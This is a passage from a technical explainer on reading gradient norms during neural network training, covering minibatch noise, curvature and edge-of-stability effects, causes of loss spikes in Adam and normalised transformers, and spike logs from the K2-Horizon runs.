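When the batch size equals the noise scale, noise makes up half of the expected squared norm. The noise scale in the example above is 10,000, so a batch of 100 is far too small to reveal the full gradient. For a 50-layer image network training on ImageNet, McCandlish and colleagues measured noise scales from 2,000 to 100,000 in the main phase of training, and up to millions near the end. With a batch of 256 images, noise would make up about 89% of the expected squared norm at a noise scale of 2,000 and 99.7% at 100,000. The noise scale tends to grow as the full gradient shrinks, so the logged norm is least informative late in training, when people are most likely to question a flat loss.

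Minibatch noise can only add to the expected squared norm, so minibatch norms that stay near zero are good evidence that the full gradient is near zero. Large minibatch norms are weak evidence that the full gradient is large, but the textbook test relies on that inference.

Measuring the norm at two batch sizes separates the parts. If $m_b$ and $m_B$ are the mean squared norms for a small batch $b$ and a large batch $B$, then

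$$\|G\|^2 = \frac{B\,m_B - b\,m_b}{B - b}.$$

In the example, batches of 100 and 10,000 give mean squared gradient norms of 1.01 and 0.02. The formula returns (200 − 101)/9,900 = 0.01, the square of the true norm. McCandlish and colleagues point out that getting both measurements takes almost no extra computation when several devices share a batch, since each device computes a gradient on its own portion before the program averages them. Single estimates are noisy and can be negative, so they need averaging over many steps. Averaging the logged norms instead does not help, because each one already includes the noise.

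A simpler method, though it takes more compute, is to enlarge the batch until the norm stops falling. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Weights Do Not Converge to Stationary Points*, did this for a network training on ImageNet. The measured norm fell from 2.68 with their smallest batch to 0.70 with about 160,000 images, where it had levelled off. Noise therefore made up about 93% of the squared norm at the smallest batch size, but the norm of 0.70 that remained at the largest came from a real gradient.

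### Why the loss can be flat while the gradient is large

If a large gradient remains after removing the noise, a small enough step would lower the loss, yet the actual steps do not. The usual reason is curvature. For a step of size $\alpha$ against the full gradient $g$, the change in the loss is approximately

$$\Delta L \approx -\alpha\, g^\top g + \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha^2\, g^\top H g,$$

where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. The slope lowers the loss by the first term, and upward curvature raises it by the second. Dividing $g^\top H g$ by $g^\top g$ gives the curvature along the gradient, $\kappa$. The step lowers the loss only if $\alpha$ is below $2/\kappa$.

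*Optimization for Training Deep Models* treats slow learning despite a strong gradient as a symptom of ill-conditioning, in which the curvature of the loss is much larger in some directions than in others. It recommends monitoring the squared gradient norm $g^\top g$ together with $g^\top H g$. In many runs the gradient norm hardly shrinks while $g^\top H g$ grows by more than a factor of ten. The learning rate then has to be very small, which slows learning.

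*Understanding the Unstable Convergence of Gradient Descent* (Ahn, Zhang and Sra, 2022) gives an example with two weights. The loss is $20a^2 + b^2$, which has curvature 40 along $a$ and 2 along $b$. At a step size of 0.05, which is 2/40, each step turns $a$ into $-a$ and multiplies $b$ by 0.9. If $a$ starts at 0.1, it alternates between 0.1 and −0.1 forever. The loss settles at 0.2 and the gradient norm at 4, although the minimum is only 0.1 away. Halving the step size takes $a$ to zero in one step, while a slightly larger step size makes $a$ grow without limit.

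Neural networks often train close to this threshold. Cohen and colleagues found in 2021 that under full-batch gradient descent, the sharpness (the largest curvature of the loss) tends to rise to about $2/\alpha$ and then hover there, a regime they named the edge of stability. Adam has a different threshold because it rescales the gradient. Ahn and colleagues prove, under mild conditions, that gradient descent from almost any starting point cannot converge to a critical point whose sharpness exceeds $2/\alpha$. If the only critical points nearby are that sharp, training longer will not make the gradient settle at zero.

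The loss need not diverge, because real loss surfaces can become less steep away from the minimum. Ahn and colleagues illustrate this with a single neuron that has to output zero for an input of 1. Its loss is $(\theta_1\tanh\theta_2)^2$, and every point with $\theta_2 = 0$ is a minimum, with sharpness $2\theta_1^2$. Training starts near the minimum at $\theta_1 = 13$, where the sharpness is 338, but the step size is stable only up to 150. The weights bounce across the line of minima and drift along it until they converge at $\theta_1$ of about 8.7, where the sharpness is about 150. Without the tanh, the same run diverges. When they trained small networks on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, the loss likewise fell unevenly with tanh or ReLU units and diverged without any activation function.

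A useful statistic for this regime is Ahn and colleagues' relative progress, which is the change in the loss divided by $\alpha\|g\|^2$, the fall predicted from the slope alone. With very small steps it is close to −1. At the edge of stability it oscillates around zero, because curvature cancels nearly all of the predicted fall. It requires only the gradient and the loss before and after a step, so it takes much less compute than the Hessian.

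Minibatch noise adds a further cost. McCandlish and colleagues give the expected change in the loss for a noisy step as

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta L] \approx -\alpha\|G\|^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha^2\left(G^\top H G + \frac{\text{tr}(H\Sigma)}{B}\right).$$

The last term measures how much of the noise falls in directions of high curvature. It can cancel the progress from a substantial gradient even when the curvature along the gradient is modest. A smaller learning rate or a larger batch reduces it.

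Tran, Zhang and Cutkosky (2024), in *Empirical Tests of Optimization Assumptions in Deep Learning*, tested for bouncing directly by computing the gradient on a fresh minibatch after each update and taking its inner product with the step just taken. A positive value means that the loss now rises in that direction, so the step has gone past the lowest point. The average was positive in almost every deep network they trained, which they interpret as the optimiser bouncing between the walls of a narrow ravine. The exception was the language model GPT-2 trained on a text collection called the Pile, but its average also turned positive when they shuffled the data. All these networks were making progress, so overshooting is normal in training and does not by itself explain a failure.

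The practical check is to lower the learning rate. Zhang and colleagues prove that if the average loss has stopped changing at a fixed learning rate while the gradient remains non-zero, a sufficiently smaller rate lowers the expected loss. The theorem covers only the next update, but their longer ImageNet runs are consistent with it. They cut the learning rate tenfold every 30 epochs, and the loss levelled off within each stage and fell again after each cut. The function class stays the same throughout, so any fall after a cut comes from better optimisation. If the loss does not fall, bouncing was probably not the main obstacle, but this is no evidence of a representational limit, because some optimisation failures, such as the dead exclusive-or network, cannot be fixed by any learning rate.

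### Successful runs that keep a large gradient

A healthy run need not end with a small gradient, although the textbook test might suggest otherwise. The chapter gives the example of a convolutional network for object detection whose gradient norm rose throughout training while its validation error fell to a low level. The plot shows the norms of individual gradient evaluations and their running average, so noise may account for some of the rise.

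Zhang and colleagues and Tran and colleagues removed most of this uncertainty by measuring gradients on the full dataset or on very large batches:

| Network and data | Study | Gradient norm during training |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet on CIFAR-10 | Zhang and colleagues | fell to about zero |
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | Tran and colleagues | fell |
| BERT, a language model, on web text, with AdamW | Tran and colleagues | fell |
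| GPT-2 on the Pile | Tran and colleagues | hardly fell |
| ResNet-101 on ImageNet, standard schedule | Zhang and colleagues | stayed roughly the same |
| Transformer-XL, a language model, on WikiText-103 | Zhang and colleagues | did not approach zero |
| ResNet-18 on ImageNet | Tran and colleagues | rose |

Zhang and colleagues tested several ordinary explanations for the large gradients. The norm was still high even after 300 epochs of training at a constant learning rate. Smaller learning rates produced larger norms, possibly because they let the weights settle into steeper regions. Sharp corners in the loss from ReLU units could not be the whole cause, because Transformer-XL has a differentiable loss and showed the same behaviour.

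Zhang and colleagues argue that the weights keep moving, but their long-run distribution becomes roughly stable. The average loss over that distribution is then constant, although the gradient at each point is not zero. The usual loss curve looks more settled than the loss really is because it averages the minibatch losses over an epoch. When Zhang and colleagues instead evaluated the full loss at the last weights of each epoch, it was much less smooth. Their theory doesn't establish whether the stable loss is a good one, so a flat loss with a large gradient is compatible with both success and failure.

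CIFAR-10 differs because the networks can fit nearly every training image. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, an example's gradient shrinks as the network becomes confident in the right answer, so the gradient norm falls as the training loss nears zero. The networks fit ImageNet and large text collections less closely. *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training* (Defazio, 2025) makes the same distinction. When a model sees each example only once and the labels are inherently noisy, as in language modelling, the minibatch norm should not approach zero even near a minimum. Much of the intuition that it should approach zero comes from older work on small datasets.

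The structure of many modern networks can also prevent training from reaching a critical point. Many contain normalisation layers, and multiplying all the weights that feed such a layer by a positive constant leaves the output unchanged. The loss is therefore flat in the direction of those weights, so its gradient is perpendicular to them. Most training also uses weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each step. When weight decay is part of the loss, it adds a gradient that points along the weights. Ahn and colleagues note that two perpendicular gradients can cancel only if both are zero, so the combined loss has no critical point unless those weights are all zero. For such a network, showing that the run is not at a critical point of the combined loss adds no information.

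Defazio uses the same right angle to explain why the gradient norm often climbs near the end of long language-model runs. With learning rate $\alpha$ and weight decay $\lambda$, Pythagoras' theorem gives the squared length of a normalised layer's weights after an SGD step:

$$\|w_{k+1}\|^2 = (1-\alpha\lambda)^2\|w_k\|^2 + \alpha^2\|g_k\|^2.$$

The gradient lengthens the weights and the decay shortens them. The two effects balance when

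$$\frac{\|g\|}{\|w\|} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2\lambda}{\alpha}}.$$

Most schedules lower the learning rate towards zero, which raises this ratio. Cutting the learning rate a hundredfold raises the ratio's balance point tenfold, but the actual ratio lags behind because smaller steps change the weights more slowly. In a language model with 120 million weights, the gradient norm more than doubled towards the end of an otherwise normal run.

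Defazio then reduced the weight decay in proportion to the learning rate, which keeps the balance point constant. This removed most of the rise and lowered the loss. The rising norm was therefore not a sign of failure, although the training recipe could be improved. On ImageNet, the same correction eliminated the sharp rise at the end but left a slower rise over the whole run that Defazio does not explain. *Towards Guided Descent* (2025), an overview of optimisation methods, lists the late rise among the known side effects of weight decay.

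### Small gradients away from critical points

The gradient norm can be very small even when the run is not close to a critical point, as Frye, Simon and colleagues (2020) showed in *Critical Point-Finding Methods Reveal Gradient-Flat Regions of Deep Network Losses*.

Frye and colleagues questioned earlier studies that had searched for critical points of neural network losses. Those studies reported that the critical points with high loss were saddles, while local minima had losses close to the best possible. If this held generally, a run at a true local minimum with a high loss would probably have reached a representational limit. But the searches used methods that try to drive the squared gradient norm to zero, and these can get stuck at points that are not critical. The gradient of $\tfrac{1}{2}\|g\|^2$ is $Hg$, which is zero at a critical point but also wherever $H$ maps a non-zero $g$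 to zero. Frye and colleagues call points of the second kind gradient-flat. At these points the loss still slopes along the gradient, but the slope is momentarily constant.

Their two-variable example includes the terms $\tfrac{1}{4}x^4 - 3x^2 + 9x$. The slope in $x$ is $x^3 - 6x + 9$, which has a local minimum of about 3.3 at $x = \sqrt{2}$. A search that minimises the gradient norm can settle there, although the only critical point is at $x = -3$. Ordinary gradient descent would keep moving downhill.

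To see how often this happens in a network, Frye and colleagues ran one of these searches 100 times on a small autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input, using shrunken images of handwritten digits. Only 14% of the searches ended with a squared gradient norm below 10⁻¹⁰, their cutoff for a likely critical point. Another 28% ended in gradient-flat regions above the cutoff, and the rest reached neither. One gradient-flat run finished with a squared norm of 0.00002, smaller than any value they saw while training the network normally. An earlier study had accepted points with squared norms up to 10⁻⁶, and many of the false critical points in this experiment would have met that threshold.

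These results weaken the numerical evidence that poor local minima are rare in practice, but they do not settle the question. Frye and colleagues found a poor local minimum in one network large enough to fit its training data perfectly, and they cite a proof that such minima exist for almost all large networks. A high loss at a critical point is therefore not enough to infer that the network cannot represent a better solution.

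"Insignificant size" has no fixed meaning for a gradient norm, partly because the norm depends on which weights the network uses to represent its function. *Optimization for Training Deep Models* notes that doubling the weights and bias going into a ReLU unit and halving the weights coming out leaves the function unchanged. But the gradient halves for the incoming weights and doubles for the outgoing ones, so two networks that compute the same function can have different gradient norms.

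The curvature along the gradient, $\kappa = g^\top H g / g^\top g$, helps to interpret both small and large gradient norms. Computing it takes a single Hessian-vector product and doesn't require constructing the full Hessian. With learning rate $\alpha$, a value near $2/\alpha$ suggests that steps are overshooting. A value near zero with a small but non-zero gradient suggests a gentle slope, where a larger learning rate or more training may help. In both cases, $\kappa$ describes the loss surface only near the current parameters.

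Good weights can be a long way from a flat region. Goodfellow, Vinyals and Saxe (2014), in *Qualitatively characterizing neural network optimization problems*, measured the loss along the straight line from a network's initial weights to its trained weights and found no significant obstacles. Frankle (2020), in *Revisiting "Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems"*, repeated the measurement and found that this held for simple digit images but not for harder tasks. For networks on CIFAR-10, the loss stayed on a plateau, with accuracy no better than guessing, until close to the trained weights. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the plateau lasted until the trained weights themselves. All of these networks could do their tasks, so a plateau at chance accuracy is no evidence that a model lacks good weights.

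## What causes loss spikes, and does the gradient norm warn of them?

A loss spike is a sudden rise of the training loss above its recent level. It is easier to diagnose than a plateau because the run has already passed through better weights. If the loss on the same data was lower before the spike, the model can attain that lower loss, so the whole rise is an optimisation artefact and not a representational limit.

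This argument explains only the rise in loss. A spike is no evidence about whether the model could get below the lowest loss it has already reached. For example, if one oversized step raises the loss of the fully trained linear model for exclusive-or from 0.25 to 0.60, restoring the earlier weights removes the extra 0.35 but not the original 0.25.

Losses have to be compared on the same data because most logs record the loss on a different minibatch at every step, and a hard minibatch has a high loss even if the weights have not changed. A new data mixture can also raise the loss. The largest of the six language models in the Institute of Foundation Models' *K2-Horizon* (2026) averaged a loss of 0.88 at the end of its first training phase and 1.10 over the first 100 steps of its second, but its developers had changed the mixture in between, so the two figures are not comparable. A reliable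 check is to evaluate the weights saved before and after the rise on one fixed set of examples.

### Scoring a spike

Counting spikes requires a rule for how large a rise must be. The Institute of Foundation Models used a robust z-score, which compares the current loss with its recent level and recent noise. If $y_t$ is the loss at step $t$ and $m_t$ is the median loss over a trailing window covering 1% of training, the score is

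$$z_t = \frac{y_t - m_t}{1.4826\,\text{MAD}_t},$$

where $\text{MAD}_t$ is the median absolute deviation: the median distance, within the window, between the loss and its rolling median. The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation when the noise follows a normal distribution. Medians are useful here because a few extreme losses would inflate an ordinary mean and standard deviation, which could hide the next spike.

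An episode starts when $z_t$ exceeds 5 and ends once it has stayed below 2 for three steps. Normally distributed noise would exceed 5 about once in 3.5 million steps, so chance alone should produce few episodes, although real losses can have heavier tails. In one short spike in the largest model, the loss rose from 0.89 to 1.07, which gave a $z_t$ of about 15 because the typical fluctuation was only about 0.012. A high $z_t$ means that the loss is unusual for that run, but it doesn't measure how much harm the spike does. The same rise in a noisier run might not count as a spike.

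### Adam's lagging second moment

Adam can take a large step when a weight's gradient suddenly grows after a quiet period. Write $m$ for Adam's running mean of the weight's gradient $g$, and $v$ for its running mean of $g^2$:

$$m \leftarrow \beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)\,g, \qquad v \leftarrow \beta_2 v + (1-\beta_2)\,g^2.$$

Ignoring small corrections, the weight then moves by the learning rate times $m/\sqrt{v}$. Suppose the gradients have been close to zero for a long time and one huge gradient $G$ arrives. Then $m$ is $(1-\beta_1)G$ and $v$ is $(1-\beta_2)G^2$, so the normalised step is

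$$\frac{|m|}{\sqrt{v}} = \frac{1-\beta_1}{\sqrt{1-\beta_2}}.$$

With $\beta_1 = 0.9$, a single huge gradient produces a normalised step of about 0.45 if $\beta_2 = 0.95$ and 3.2 if $\beta_2 = 0.999$. A long run of identical gradients gives a step of 1, and pure noise typically gives about 0.23. If the huge gradient repeats for ten steps, the normalised step reaches about 1.0 with $\beta_2 = 0.95$ and 6.5 with $\beta_2 = 0.999$. Many weights may jump like this at the same time.

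The size of $G$ cancels out, which limits what gradient clipping can do. Clipping the huge gradient to a tenth of its size leaves the step unchanged if the clipped gradient is still much larger than the earlier ones. Molybog and colleagues observed this kind of event in large-scale training in 2023. The gradients and second moments of the early layers decayed towards zero, then jumped when a large gradient arrived.

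A lagging second moment can also destabilise training without a single huge gradient. Dividing each gradient by $\sqrt{v}$ rescales the curvature, so the stability of Adam depends on the preconditioned sharpness: the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian after dividing each row by that weight's $\sqrt{v}$. Without the running mean of gradients, the threshold would be $2/\alpha$ for a learning rate $\alpha$, as in ordinary gradient descent. The running mean raises it. Along one direction with preconditioned curvature $\lambda$, and with $v$ held fixed, the distance $x$ from the minimum follows

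$$x_{t+1} = \left(1+\beta_1-\alpha(1-\beta_1)\lambda\right)x_t - \beta_1 x_{t-1}.$$

The oscillations die out only if

$$\lambda < \frac{2(1+\beta_1)}{(1-\beta_1)\,\alpha},$$

which is $38/\alpha$ for $\beta_1 = 0.9$.

In *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam*, Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue that spikes begin when $v$ stops tracking the squared gradients. If the new squared gradients are much smaller than $v$, they contribute almost nothing to it, so $v$ keeps decaying at the rate set by $\beta_2$ even after the gradients start to grow. Each halving of $\sqrt{v}$ doubles the preconditioned sharpness, and the loss spikes once it has stayed above the threshold for long enough. The gradients eventually become large enough to raise $v$ again, which brings the steps back under control.

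Bai and colleagues propose predicting loss spikes from the curvature along the gradient, because high curvature in some other direction need not raise the loss on the next step. They find that the shape of the loss surface is not enough to explain the spikes, whereas an older explanation attributed them to the surface getting sharper as the loss falls. Their experiments range from small networks to large transformers. Lowering $\beta_2$ can reduce the spikes, as the mechanism implies.

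### Shrinking weights

Normalisation layers can also cause high curvature. The loss does not depend on the overall size of the weights that feed such a layer, so halving them doubles the gradient and quadruples the curvature. Weight decay keeps shrinking these weights even though this does not lower the loss.

Li, Zhou and Xu (2026), in *Weight-norm Criticality*, turn this into a critical weight norm for each layer. If a layer's weights have norm $\|u\|$ and the curvature along their gradient is $\kappa_u$, the critical norm is

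$$c = \|u\|\sqrt{\frac{\alpha\,\kappa_u}{2}}.$$

For example, a layer with norm 10, curvature 50 and a learning rate $\alpha$ of 0.01 has a critical norm of 5. If weight decay shrinks the layer to that norm without changing its direction, the curvature rises to 200, which equals $2/\alpha$. The critical norm changes during training because the curvature also depends on the direction of the weights.

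To test whether spikes require normalisation, Li and colleagues first trained small networks on handwritten digits with several strengths of weight decay. Stronger decay caused spikes in networks with normalisation layers but not in otherwise similar networks without them. When they tracked individual layers, pronounced spikes coincided with long periods when a layer's weight norm was below its critical value. They filtered out brief crossings. These often did no visible harm, so a single crossing does not reliably warn of a spike.

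They also trained a transformer with 187 million weights at weight decays of 0, 0.5 and 1, and found more spikes at higher decay. Turning decay off only in the feed-forward blocks reduced the spikes and lowered the loss. This supports their account, but the settings were extreme. At the peak learning rate, a decay of 0.5 shrank the weights by 0.05% per step, about 50 times faster than in the largest K2-Horizon model. The theory also applies only approximately to transformers, because rescaling their weights can change their output.

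A spike can arise late in training even without Adam, weight decay or minibatches. Gao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanism Study of Delayed Loss Spikes in Batch-Normalized Linear Models*, prove this for linear regression with batch normalisation, under full-batch gradient descent. The model has a weight vector $w$ and a separate output scale that multiplies the gradient for $w$, so the steps in $w$ get larger as the scale grows during normal learning. If $\alpha/\|w\|^2$ is below one threshold, the direction of $w$ keeps improving. If it lies in a certain higher range, the direction first improves and then gets worse, and the delay is longer when $w$ was already close to the best direction. The worsening stops within a bounded number of steps because the gradient lengthens $w$, which makes later steps smaller relative to it. Gao and colleagues present this as a stylised mechanism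 rather than a general explanation of spikes in neural networks, but it shows that a spike can follow a long stable stretch without a bad batch or a hardware fault.

### Growing logits and rounding error

Transformers use scores called logits in two places. Attention logits determine how much each position in the text draws on the others, and output logits determine the probability of each possible next token (a word or word-piece). Both can grow during training until small changes in the weights have large effects. A common remedy for growth in attention logits is QK-Norm, which normalises the query and key vectors whose products give the logits.

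Google's developers identified the output-logit problem while training PaLM, a 2022 large language model. They added the z-loss, a penalty that keeps the logits from drifting far from zero and is unrelated to the z-score used for counting spikes. Many training recipes still include the z-loss, but it remained unclear why growing output logits would cause a spike.

Puzzlingly, much of the growth should be harmless. For example, adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged in exact arithmetic. Plain SGD doesn't cause this kind of shift through the average of the output layer's weight vectors. The derivatives of the loss with respect to the logits sum to zero, because the predicted and target probabilities each sum to 1, so the average stays fixed. Adam divides the gradient for each token by a different amount, so the average can drift and push all the logits in the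 same direction.

Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) found in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* that the drift matters because computers round the logits. BF16, a common 16-bit format, has eight significant binary digits, so the numbers it can represent between 256 and 512 are 2 apart. Logits of 300 and 300.9 both become 300, so two tokens get the same probability when one should be about 2.5 times as likely as the other. Near 1 the spacing is less than 0.01, and rounding would preserve the same difference.

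Chen and colleagues studied what they call time-bomb spikes, in which a run seems to train normally for most of its length, then its loss rises and never recovers. They trained models with 28 million weights on 16 billion tokens, using a high learning rate, and varied only the precision of the output layer. Models that stored and computed that layer in BF16 failed first. Those that kept a 32-bit copy of the weights but computed in BF16 failed later, and those that used 32 bits for both stayed stable for all five random seeds. The output logits grew in the 32-bit runs too, so logit growth alone was not enough to cause the failures.

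To measure the rounding error, Chen and colleagues computed the logits twice from the same internal state, once in BF16 and once in 32 bits, and took the root-mean-square difference. This error grew by orders of magnitude before each failure. The z-loss, re-centring the output weights after every step, and training the output layer with SGD plus momentum each kept the error small and prevented the failures. Switching to SGD changes only the optimiser and leaves the function class unchanged, so its success confirms that the failure was an optimisation artefact. They caution that spikes provoked by high learning rates in small models may differ from those in ordinary large runs.

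Each mechanism has its own identifying statistic and its own repair:

| Mechanism | Statistic that identifies it | Repair that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| Adam's second moment lags | squared gradient relative to $v$; preconditioned curvature along the gradient | lower $\beta_2$ |
| Normalised weights shrink | each layer's weight norm relative to its critical norm | less weight decay on those layers |
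| Attention logits grow | largest attention logit | QK-Norm |
| Output logits drift and lose precision | difference between low-precision and high-precision logits | higher precision, z-loss, re-centring, or SGD with momentum on the output layer |

The global gradient norm does not distinguish these causes. It could still be a useful alarm if it rose well before the loss.

### The gradient norm before spikes in K2-Horizon

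K2-Horizon has an unusually complete record for testing this, because its developers logged every training step of six models, including the parts they later discarded. When they saw problems with the loss, they resumed from a saved checkpoint. A rollback here means going back more than 250 steps, the usual interval between checkpoints. The 375B model had two pre-training phases with separate step counts.

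| Run | Steps | Spike episodes kept | Spike episodes discarded | Share of episodes in first 40% | Rollbacks | Deepest rollback, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 0.6 million | 65 | 2 | 91% | 3 | 6,005 |
| 3.7B | 1.1 million | 225 | 1 | 46% | 1 | 453 |
| 7B | 1.1 million | 403 | 106 | 43% | 43 | 22,124 |
| 32B | 1.1 million | 100 | 5 | 52% | 13 | 2,747 |
| 36B | 1.1 million | 30 | 3 | 67% | 5 | 2,072 |
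| 375B, phase 1 | 0.21 million | 83 | 184 | 49% | 29 | 4,217 |
| 375B, phase 2 | 0.24 million | 71 | 38 | 62% | 11 | 3,761 |

The number of spikes is a poor guide to how much trouble a run had. The 3.7B model had 226 spike episodes but needed only one rollback, while the first phase of the 375B model had 267 and needed 29. Half of the spikes kept from that phase lasted four steps or fewer, although their median peak score was about 17 and the highest was about 950. A replayed spike is counted again, so one difficult stretch can add many episodes to the discarded count.

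Spikes continued late into every run except the 0.9B model's. That model's learning rate decayed throughout training, while the other models' rates stayed at their peak. The Institute of Foundation Models suggests that the constant learning rate kept the spikes going. The 375B model's later mid-training fits this idea. As the learning rate fell, it had only 12 episodes in 57,000 steps, most barely above the threshold. But the data and the length of the training texts also changed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the learning rate.

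To test whether the gradient norm warns of spikes, the developers of the 375B model estimated the odds of a spike starting at each step from the norms at earlier steps. They adjusted for how recently the run had restarted and for how recent and frequent its earlier spikes were. A rise of one standard deviation in the logarithm of the norm over the preceding ten steps multiplied the odds by 1.9 in phase 1 and 1.8 in phase 2. Rises 11 to 100 steps earlier had no measurable effect.

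Spikes are rare, so nearly doubling the odds of one still leaves them low. Phase 1 had 267 episodes in at least 210,000 steps, so a spike began on at most about 0.13% of steps. If the same multiplier applies to larger rises, a norm three standard deviations above normal raises the odds about sevenfold. An alarm at that level would still be followed by a spike beginning at the next step less than 1% of the time.

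Ten steps is also so close to the onset that the rise may be part of the spike itself, which is how the Institute of Foundation Models interprets it. An instability caused by curvature would naturally behave this way. At a distance $x$ from the minimum along a direction with curvature $S$, the gradient is $Sx$ and the excess loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}Sx^2$. If $S$ is 1,000 and $x$ is 0.001, the gradient is 1 but the excess loss is only 0.0005. A tenfold increase in $x$ raises the gradient to 10 and the excess loss to 0.05. The rise in the gradient therefore becomes visible before the rise in the loss, but only shortly before. A tenfold increase in $x$ takes about 24 steps if $x$ grows by 10% per step, and fewer than four if it doubles each step.

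The clipping threshold would not have worked as an alarm either. The norm before clipping exceeded the threshold of 1.0 on about 1.5% of steps in phase 1 and 0.5% in phase 2. In phase 1 that was more than 3,000 steps, or over ten for each spike episode, though some of them probably occurred during the spikes. The spikes happened even though clipping was active throughout. The automatic monitor that restarted the run used only the loss. Every half hour it checked for ten consecutive steps with a loss above 0.97, at least one of them above 1.2.

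### A bad batch or a fragile state?

When a spike follows an unusual minibatch, the data could have caused it, or the weights and optimiser state could already have been close to instability. One part of the 375B run comes close to testing this. Around step 199,555 the loss rose from roughly 0.9 to 18, and training restarted from the checkpoint saved at step 199,500. Over ten resumes, six attempts reached step 199,538, and in five of them the loss spiked there or within four steps.

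The developers then restarted from step 196,000. The run passed step 199,538 without a spike, and so did four later resumes from the new run's step 199,500. If every attempt used the same batches in the same order, the data around step 199,538 could not have caused the spike alone, and the weights and optimiser state at that point must also have mattered. The data probably contributed, because the earlier attempts failed at almost the same step. Most likely, the weights and optimiser state had left the run close to instability, and particular batches then triggered the spike.

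Going back further did not stop the spikes for good; they returned near steps 199,860, 199,900 and 200,520. The run resumed from step 200,500 more than 40 times, and only a rollback to step 200,000 got it past that stretch. Restarting from the old checkpoint with different batches would show how much the particular data mattered, but that comparison is missing.

Chen and colleagues made a similar comparison in smaller models, where the loss spiked quickly and then recovered. Skipping the batches that triggered a spike and restoring the optimiser state only postponed the next spike. Excluding the highest-loss tokens, as few as 0.2% of the total, suppressed the visible spikes but made the models learn less well. In five pairs of runs with matching seeds, adding learnable scale factors to the normalisation layers greatly reduced the spikes. This again suggests that the spikes came from the model's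 state rather than from a few bad examples.

PaLM's developers got past loss spikes by restarting from an earlier checkpoint and skipping some batches. When they trained on the same batches from a different checkpoint, the spikes did not return. Skipping batches can therefore get a run past a spike without identifying its cause.

### A successful warning in small transformers

The gradient norm performed much better in a small-scale test. In *What Can a Time Series of Loss, Weight Norm, or Neuron Activation...* (2026), Karlov and Kravatskiy trained small transformers to add two numbers modulo 97. These networks show slingshot spikes, which are abrupt rises in the loss that can occur after a network has fitted its training data and are usually followed by recovery. Karlov and Kravatskiy chose a warning threshold for each statistic on one set of runs, allowing at most two false alarms per 10,000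 updates, then tested it on new runs with 23 spikes. A warning counted if it came within the 500 updates before a spike.

| Statistic | Spikes caught | False alarms per 10,000 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum loss since the last check | 23 of 23 | 2.34 |
| Roughness of the loss | 23 of 23 | 2.44 |
| Minimum gradient norm since the last check | 22 of 23 | 2.34 |
| Largest update norm | 15 of 23 | 2.34 |
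| Largest attention logit | 4 of 23 | 1.70 |

Roughness is the size of the loss's step-to-step changes relative to its overall variation, both on a logarithmic scale. The gradient norm did well, but it offered no advantage over the loss, which every training run already records. Across the 16 test runs of 8,000 updates each, the gradient-norm rule caught 22 spikes and raised up to 30 false alarms.

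Several differences could explain why the norm predicted spikes here but not in K2-Horizon. The test in the small transformers was whether a spike would occur within the next 500 updates, whereas the K2-Horizon analysis tested whether one would begin at the next step. The spikes were also far larger. Karlov and Kravatskiy required the loss to rise at least tenfold, while a typical spike in the 375B model raised it by roughly a fifth.

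The training data also matter. Addition modulo 97 has only 9,409 possible questions, and the networks trained on at most half of them. Once they fit those examples, the loss and the gradients from individual examples become small, so there is little noise to obscure a change in the gradient norm. A very low gradient norm may only show that the network has reached the stage at which slingshots occur. A language model trained mostly on new text never reaches that stage, and minibatch noise keeps its gradient norm fluctuating.

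The small transformers probably also had fewer causes of spikes. Liu et al. (2026) and Barron et al. (2026) trace slingshots to numerical errors in the gradient of the cross-entropy loss. A threshold tuned to one cause on one task may not transfer to a large run with several causes. For example, the largest attention logit identifies one mechanism in large transformers, but it missed 19 of the 23 slingshots.

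### Earlier warnings in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a language model writes answers, a program checks them, and training makes the answers that pass more likely. The training loss is hard to compare over time because the model keeps generating new data, so accuracy on a fixed set of problems is a better measure. If an earlier checkpoint solved more of those problems, the later decline was not caused by a limit on what the model can represent.

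These systems usually generate answers with a fast inference engine and compute gradients with a separate training engine. Both engines use the same model weights, but they give slightly different probabilities because their arithmetic and implementation differ. In *Probing RLVR Training Instability through the Lens of Objective-Level Hacking*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2026) measured this mismatch by dividing each token's probability under the training engine by its probability under the inference engine. The ratio would always be 1 if the engines agreed, so its standard deviation across tokens shows how far they differ.

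Dong and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems and deliberately gave unlikely tokens too much or too little weight in the objective. The mismatch rose noticeably while the gradient norm and the token entropy, a measure of how varied the model's choices are, still looked normal. All three became abnormal later, when training collapsed. The mismatch therefore gave an earlier warning in this experiment, but that comparison is based only on the shape of the curves. Without a fixed threshold and a count of false alarms, it is unclear how well the mismatch would work as an alarm in other runs.

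In the experiments, giving unlikely tokens even 20% extra weight made the mismatch between the two engines grow, while random changes to the weights that averaged out to zero did not. Dong and colleagues argue that a consistent bias rewards the model for widening the mismatch, which then increases the bias. Correcting the objective for the mismatch slowed its growth, even though the correction did not change either engine. Returning to an earlier checkpoint or changing the training batches did not prevent the collapse, because the biased objective was still in place.

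## How can training fail while the gradient norms look healthy?

In Dong and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs, the gradient norm still looked normal while the model was heading for collapse. A norm measures only the length of the gradient, not whether it points towards good weights or depends on the task at all.

Suppose we already know some weights $w^*$ that do the task. After one step of size $\alpha$ against the gradient $g$, the squared distance to them is

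$$\|w_{k+1}-w^*\|^2 = \|w_k-w^*\|^2 - 2\alpha\,\|g\|\,\|w_k-w^*\|\cos\theta + \alpha^2\|g\|^2,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the step and the straight line to $w^*$. The step brings the weights closer only if $\cos\theta$ is greater than $\alpha\|g\|/(2\|w_k-w^*\|)$. If the step is at right angles to that line, a larger norm just takes the weights further away. In a network with a million weights, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.001 with any fixed direction, so a gradient made mostly of noise can have an ordinary length and make almost no progress.

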